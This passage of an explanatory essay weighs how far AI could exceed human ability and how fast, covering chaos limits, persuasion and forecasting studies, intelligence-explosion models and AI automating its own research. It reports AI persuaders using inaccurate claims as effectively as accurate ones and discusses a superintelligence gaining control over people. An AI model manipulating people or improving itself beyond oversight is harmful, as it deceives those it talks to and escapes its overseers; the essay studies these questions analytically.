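Kelly's better objection is that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also expects trade-offs, so a machine designed to do everything would be worse at each task than a machine specialized for it. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

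He is right that there is no single scale of intelligence, though placing mice, chimpanzees and Einstein along one line assumes there is. But some comparisons are still possible. If one system scores 9 at mathematics and 4 at negotiation, and another scores 5 and 8, neither is simply smarter. A system that scores 9 at both is better than either, however much weight each skill gets. Calling a system superintelligent means claiming that it is better in this way. The variety of tasks makes such a system harder to build, but the idea still makes sense. Trade-offs are also less of a problem for software than for a bulldozer, since a superintelligence could consist of many specialized models working together.

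Genewein and colleagues use a theoretical measure, the Legg–Hutter score, that combines all the dimensions into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is an agent, μ is a task, and V is the total reward the agent can expect on that task. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. The sum covers every task a computer could simulate. A hypothetical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, because it considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones and plans accordingly.

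So intelligence in this sense has a ceiling. But no real computer could run AIXI, and nobody knows how close to it a practical machine could get or how far below it humans are. Kelly could also object to the weights given to different tasks, because an agent's rank depends on which tasks count most.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human level, and their reasons come from the hardware. They list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow with more computing power:

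- They take in and put out information faster. Current models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, or work on more things at once.
- They can hold and memorize far more.
- They can move to a better computer.
- They can make perfect copies of themselves, including everything they have learned.
- The copies can share experience directly, without having to explain it to each other.

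Copying matters most to how far above human level a machine could be. A human surgeon needs many years of training, and the next one has to start from the beginning, but a company with one AI surgeon could make a million copies of it. The copies would also get cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years if the trend lasted.

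But a million copies can't solve a problem that requires an insight none of them can have. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues are most confident about groups of AI systems and less confident about a single mind. They also report a possible disadvantage of digital minds, suggested by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. Because people can only communicate slowly, they have to form deep, compact models of the world, which machines that communicate faster may never need to do.

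### What chaos rules out

Heninger and Johnson argue that a task can have little headroom either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They look for tasks of the second kind in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially.

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If e₀ is the error in the first measurement, the error after t days is

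e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2).

If a forecast's error starts at e₀ and doubles every two days, the forecast becomes useless after 2 × log₂(E/e₀) days, where E is the error at which it stops being useful. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides e₀ by 1,000 and adds 2 × log₂(1,000) days, or about 20. Adding another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. A superintelligence with much better instruments would therefore gain only a few weeks, and quantum physics limits how precise its measurements could become.

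The two-day figure is only an example, but the problem is real. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate. They also report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether this makes a whole person unpredictable, but if it does, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over people. It could still predict averages, just as climate scientists can predict that July will be warmer than January.

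In a LessWrong discussion of the post *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, readers raised a good objection that a limit on prediction doesn't have to be a limit on achievement. People can't predict the weather a month ahead, but they can build houses that are comfortable in any weather. Similarly, a good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes unpredictable.

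Regular correction also helps. If errors double every two days, they grow by a factor of about 1.4 in one day. An agent that measures the situation every day and fully corrects any deviation never faces an error much larger than 1.4 times its measurement error, even over a century. One reader pointed out that the agent loses control once it loses contact with the system. Another added that opponents who react faster can cancel out its efforts.

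The other objection was that a machine could be far from omniscient and still be far above humans. One reader imagined an AI that could do whatever ten trillion unusually smart people could do working together at 100 times normal speed, but that still couldn't predict next month's weather.

Chaos is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts in which a machine foresees every human reaction for years and arranges everything in advance, but a much weaker reason to doubt those in which it watches what people do and adapts. The same reasoning applies to optimistic forecasts. Chaos makes it less credible that AI will predict the economy decades ahead, but AI could still help governments respond faster to a recession.

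### Limits that settle very little

Chaos is one of several limits on any intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds:

| Limit | What it means for a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing information takes energy |
| Real time | An experiment on a living organism, an economy or a society takes as long as it takes, unless a simulation is precise enough to replace it |
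| Moving matter | Building things requires time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision, and no agent can observe or control everything |
| Complexity | Some problems require impractical amounts of computation as they get larger |
| Logic | Some questions have no answer that any program can find |

The list shows that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful. But Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from the list whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing aging, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate.

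Some of the limits are far above human level. Signals in human nerves travel at about 100 meters per second at most, so the speed of light would allow signals three million times faster. Results about computational complexity mostly concern the worst cases, and an approximate answer that is good enough in practice often takes far less computation. A forecaster therefore can't conclude that a machine will never cure aging just because it has to obey the laws of physics, or that it will just because no law of physics forbids it.

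### What a small advantage is worth

Even a machine with real advantages might not achieve much more than people do. A modest difference in skill often has little effect on the result of a single contest. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a chess player who overrates himself, mentions that a player rated 2,330 has odds of 40 to 60 against one rated 2,400.

Repeating a contest makes the stronger player more likely to come out ahead. By the Elo formula, a player with a 100-point advantage expects a score of 64% per game. If there are no draws and the games are independent, this player expects 64 wins in 100 games, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.64 × 0.36), or 4.8. Winning 50 or fewer would be almost three standard deviations below average, so the stronger player has a better than 99% chance of winning most of the games.

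Many real contests, such as trading, advertising and breaking into computers, are long series of similar attempts, so even a slightly smarter machine could dominate them. The calculation doesn't help with a single decisive contest, which the weaker side would still have a 36% chance of winning. It also fails if the games aren't independent. For example, a person who finds a weakness in a program may be able to exploit it every time. People still used special "anti-computer" strategies for years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

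Kelly expects little practical difference for a different reason. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." He argues that no mind could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet and somebody has to do the experiments.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for thinking and six for experiments and trials. A machine that thinks 100 times faster would reduce the total to 6.04 years, and thinking even faster could never bring it below six. Kelly's argument is strong against people who expect a cure for cancer within a week. But a smarter machine might also choose better experiments, need fewer of them and run more at the same time. And in mathematics and programming, people can test many ideas without a laboratory, so thinking makes up a much larger share of the work.

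### A prediction about persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, have made a testable version of the claim that there is little room for improvement above human level. On their blog, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially if those teams have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

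*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, already describes these predictions as falsified or soon to be. The evidence against them from 2026 is much stronger for persuasion than for forecasting, and in both areas the tests don't measure exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions about.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary volunteers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Some of them later returned for coaching, where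 they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion, in points, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

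The researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, while conversations with professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years, raised them by 6.6 pence.

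Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, more claims were associated with larger changes in opinion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

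So there was room to exceed human persuasion, and one of the six digital advantages was enough to do it. The AI could produce far more arguments than a champion debater in the same time, so its arguments didn't have to be better. Someone who looked only at the quality of individual messages would have concluded that there was little room for improvement.

The effects also shrank over time. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donations. An AI might have to keep talking to people to change their opinions permanently.

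These results contradict any general claim that trained humans are close to the ceiling in persuasion. They don't directly test the prediction about self-interest, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little. The human persuaders also worked alone, without AI tools, and only by text with strangers, so a person who has known someone for twenty years may still be more persuasive than any chatbot.

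### Forecasting tournaments

Humans kept their lead longer in forecasting. Professional forecasters beat AI systems in all four quarterly Metaculus tournaments listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, which ran from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The gap was wider in the last quarter than in the first. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

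The gap then closed quickly. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

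The July comparison has serious weaknesses. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it estimates statistically how they would have done on the new questions. It acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in that study worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also specifies teams.

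Good Judgment suspects that some AI systems are mostly copying market prices. It cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none clearly beat the market price they were given. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either.

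Tournament wins are weak evidence as well. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls them "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Its author, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, thinks their main advantage is again speed and breadth. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question, and AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

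We should expect AI to match the best human forecasters if both have reached the limit of how accurate forecasts can be, or if AI is passing through human level as it improves. We can't tell from the results so far which explanation is right.

Other evidence about the ceiling is mixed. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI systems with the betting market on 104 matches. The market's Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts, was 0.469, and the best AI's was 0.471. This could mean nobody can do much better at predicting football, or only that AI systems with web access pick up information already reflected in the market's odds. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses a study in which the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by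 only 3% for sports and 6% for films. He accepts that the remaining error may be irreducible but leans about 70 to 30 toward more room for improvement at the top.

People vary widely in forecasting skill, which makes it less likely that the best of them have reached the limit of what is possible. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. It also reports that one developer of AI forecasters turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so the developer was probably lucky as well as skilled. Such profits are compatible with the finding that no forecaster beat the price on the benchmark, because a trader can choose to bet only when the price looks wrong, while a forecaster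 on the benchmark has to answer every question.

Most of these tests include questions about sports, temperatures or share prices, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about geopolitical events. Decision-makers also want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts think they still trail the top superforecasters on them. Nobody has yet shown that AI meaningfully outperforms a trained team with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, so this part of the prediction has not been disproved. A decisive test would compare current AI systems with such teams on new geopolitical questions, let both update their forecasts, and be repeated for several years to see whether the AI systems pull ahead.

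## Estimate how quickly the gap could grow

If machines can go far beyond human level, how well people cope will depend partly on how long that takes. The main reason to expect it to happen quickly is still Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a current version of the argument. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

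Engineers already use computers to design faster chips, so this kind of feedback is not new. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it could take over a growing share of the research, and eventually all of it. They focus on software because a company can use a better program for research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### A simple model of the loop

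Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and let R be research effort. A standard model from the economics of innovation is

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β).

The left side is how fast efficiency improves, and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much progress extra researchers add. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

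Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × R^λ × A^(−β). While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

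Researchers usually express this as the returns parameter, r = λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. With r = 1.2, λ is 0.6, and each doubling takes 7% less time than the previous one. With r = 0.8, λ is 0.4, and each takes 7% more.

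| Improvement in efficiency | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 1.0 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings (4-fold) | 11.6 | 12 | 12.4 |
| 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 45 | 60 | 84 |
| 20 doublings (about 1 million-fold) | 67 | 120 | 251 |

After about a year, the fastest and slowest cases are less than a month apart, far too little to detect with today's rough measurements. By the twentieth doubling, they are more than 15 years apart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a measure like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Self-amplifying progress can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be fast without amplifying itself.

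The starting speed matters as well as r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. They base this on OpenAI having enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and on models using about 500,000 tokens on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

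A workforce that large might make the first doubling much shorter. If it took one month instead of six, ten doublings would take only 14 months even with r = 0.8, and twenty would take 42. Both times are shorter than in the table's r = 1.2 case. Progress could therefore be fast even if it fades after full automation.

### How large r is

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares recent software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. It finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

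Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the Chan paper, so its agreement with the Forethought report is not independent confirmation.

Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. On these assumptions, the pace of progress reaches ten times its present level after about 17 months, and developers would then need only about five weeks for what now takes them a year.

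A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, although the same paper warns that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. But if λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up still comes, after about 23 months instead of 17. The prediction of acceleration depends on r, and the estimate of r has larger problems.

Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress that these estimates credit to research may have come from bigger computers. If so, r on fixed hardware would be lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could mean that r is higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people named on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

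In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count computing power as part of research effort. They assume that effort and software efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. But the estimates of software progress they list vary widely. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. If it grew 2.5-fold, which is one estimate for the main training stage of the largest models, r would be 0.83. The data therefore don't justify being sure that progress will accelerate after full automation, or that it will fade.

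### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and a fixed amount of hardware can run only a limited number of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. Millions of AI researchers sharing those computers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

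How serious this is depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If they do, making software twice as efficient doesn't let the same computers run more experiments, because the models also double in effective size and each experiment needs twice as much work. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion in this case.

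If small experiments can show what will work in large models, most of the problem goes away. Researchers can already predict some results this way, but other ideas bring large gains only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings relatively small gains when there is little computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 makes the system a hundred times more capable, but raising it further has no effect. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation, that researchers may have found ideas that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger, and might find other kinds if that growth stopped.

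Forethought accepts that limited computing power and long training runs would slow progress, but thinks there are plausible ways around both, since better algorithms have already made experiments and training more efficient. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labor can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Companies could measure this by giving research teams random amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

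Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own practice material in programming, where a computer can check the answer, but progress in biology may still depend on slow experiments.

Money could loosen some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. But this loop is slower and faces political obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

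### Why growth would not become infinite

In the table's r = 1.2 case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 90 months. Taken literally, the model predicts infinite efficiency by then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much this prediction depends on treating research as a continuous flow.

Real research goes in rounds. An AI system helps to build an improved one, which then helps to build the next. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement over that period is finite, however large the individual improvements are.

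Growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. The size of the improvements hardly matters. If rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and ability becomes infinite even if each round adds just one point. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite, even if each round multiplies it by a far larger number than the last.

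Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could make the whole loop arbitrarily short. Chan and colleagues estimate that a large training run takes three months or more. Some changes, such as rewriting the tools around a model, take seconds, but Ord expects that kind of improvement to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves.

This makes an intelligence explosion very unlikely if the term means, as Cunningham and colleagues use it, that ability goes to infinity in finite time. It counts much less against the version that Chan and colleagues describe, because compressing years of progress into months doesn't require infinite growth. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. In one scenario he finds plausible, growth accelerates while the rounds get shorter, then settles at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally levels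 off.

His analysis also limits what early measurements can show. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would conclude that it was heading for infinity. If the same pattern continued forever, however, ability would still be finite at every date. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold of 1.)

He adds that models like this one describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, because in them higher efficiency means more AI researchers, not smarter ones. If a million mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, the model may underestimate what smarter systems would add.

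### Ten years of effective compute

A forecaster who distrusts the feedback loop can extend past trends instead. Genewein and colleagues do this for effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to 10-fold. Ten more years at that rate would increase effective compute 10-billion-fold.

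Small errors in the estimates compound into very large ones over ten years. Without the rounding, effective compute would grow about 32-billion-fold in a decade. If each factor is actually 20% higher than estimated, effective compute grows 19.44-fold a year and almost 8-trillion-fold in a decade. If each is 20% lower, it grows 5.76-fold a year and about 40-million-fold in a decade. The higher total is 1.5^30, or about 190,000, times the lower one.

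The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent and typically 20% each, the ten-year total would typically be too high or too low by a factor of about 30. But the errors may be larger than 20%. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, which alone would multiply the ten-year total by 1,024.

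Ability grows much more slowly than effective compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. If that relationship holds so far beyond the data, the 190,000-fold difference between the high and low forecasts would amount to about 79 points. That is about five times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher.

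This uncertainty is a poor reason to expect little change, because even the low forecast is a 40-million-fold increase in effective compute. If spending on hardware stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow about 3-million-fold. Someone who expects AI to stall has to argue that the trends will not continue, or that increases in effective compute will stop producing more ability.

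### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people at the company wrote the code themselves until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 used coding agents that wrote and edited whole files. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

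OpenAI's spending on coding agents shows a similar rise. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a chart from the company in which the median researcher's spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. But this measures how much researchers use AI, and they could use it more without making progress any faster.

Anthropic's 26% figure doesn't show a large acceleration either. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed this way, and 90% to increase it tenfold. The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if the tasks AI does alone matter least.

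AI has improved most at engineering. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark describes a test in which models speed up the training of a small language model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made training 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. On another test, in which AI systems carry out the final training of small models, the best systems scored 25% to 28% in April, compared with 51% for human researchers.

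Optimizing code is a favorable case for AI because a computer can measure the result immediately. Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress on such tasks may come in "growth spurts". Suppose training requires two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would be only twice as efficient.

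Choosing questions and judging results may be harder to automate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Trehan and Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both coming up with good ideas and carrying them out. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But Chan and colleagues also mention an AI-written paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading AI conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models.

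Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but he doubts that it has to. He thinks the field advances mainly when people make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. He puts the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. This forecast covers only full automation, so someone who accepts 60% and thinks r is equally likely to be above or below 1 should give 30% to full automation followed by acceleration.

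### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Progress could also accelerate before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when better AI would be enough to keep speeding up AI progress without more people or computing power. In their model this happens when

r × (gain in research productivity per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

If r = 1, each point on the Epoch index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

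The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 index points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have produced more than a ninefold gain. Even 9% may be too high, because staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

However, the conclusion depends on very uncertain inputs. If r is 2.1, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, the threshold falls to about 7% and the 9% gain exceeds it. The gain per point may also have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight brought a 19% gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, call the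 calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Researchers disagree about the same point. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers largely agreed that AI would go from assisting with research to doing it independently, but disagreed about what would happen next. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence, but they also have more to gain from believing that growth will be explosive.

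Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. Outsiders might then learn about an acceleration only after it had begun. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much the companies spend running AI for research, a figure required to estimate the strength of the loop with their model.

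## Check how earlier AI forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting AI for about seventy years, and many of the dates they named have passed. We can therefore check how far off those forecasts were and in which direction, which we can't yet do for forecasts about an intelligence explosion.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

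Suppose events of some kind happen 60% of the time. A forecaster who always says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, when the event happens and 0.9², or 0.81, when it doesn't. The average is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

A forecaster who always says 60% averages

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

The overconfident forecaster does worse than even someone who says 50% every time. If q is how often the event happens and p is the stated probability, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term, which is 0.09 for the overconfident forecaster, is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating.

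On a single event, though, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score 60% of the time. Over ten independent events, this forecaster scores better only if at least eight happen, which still has a 17% chance. If all ten events depend on the same thing, they are hardly more informative than one. Many AI forecasts are linked in this way, because faster progress raises AI scores on every test.

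Forecasts of quantities need a different check, which is to count how often the true value falls outside the forecaster's range. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini, an AI security researcher, invited readers to answer about 30 questions. Half ask for the probability of an event, and half for a range that the reader is 90% sure will contain the answer. He planned to send people their old answers every January from 2026 to 2030. A well-calibrated person who answers 15 range questions should miss one or two. Someone who misses five is very probably overconfident, since bad luck would cause that only about 1% of the time if the questions were independent. Carlini wanted people to write their answers down because many people he speaks with are very confident about AI's future, and he thinks they would have been just as confident five years earlier, and completely wrong.

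### Simon and the predictions that failed

The best-known early predictions came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. In 1957 he said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the chess prediction took forty years instead of ten. The 1965 prediction was due by 1985 and still hasn't come true.

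Simon was more optimistic than many in his field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 1% said ten years, 17% said twenty, 19% said fifty and 25% said more than fifty. The published figures add up to 62%. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, 100 of 123 people thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

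Published predictions are a biased sample of what researchers thought. AI Impacts suggests two reasons why they lean early: optimists are more likely to go into the field, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. Predictors most often said AI was roughly 15 to 25 years away, and the same was true of the 15 predictions that had already failed. Only 12 of the 55 predictions the researchers could check fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy, which contradicts the joke that AI experts expect the technology to arrive just before they die.

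Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rests on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) points out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. The data never divided people into experts and non-experts, and several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made a mistake.

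Grace's post includes a new breakdown by Armstrong:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

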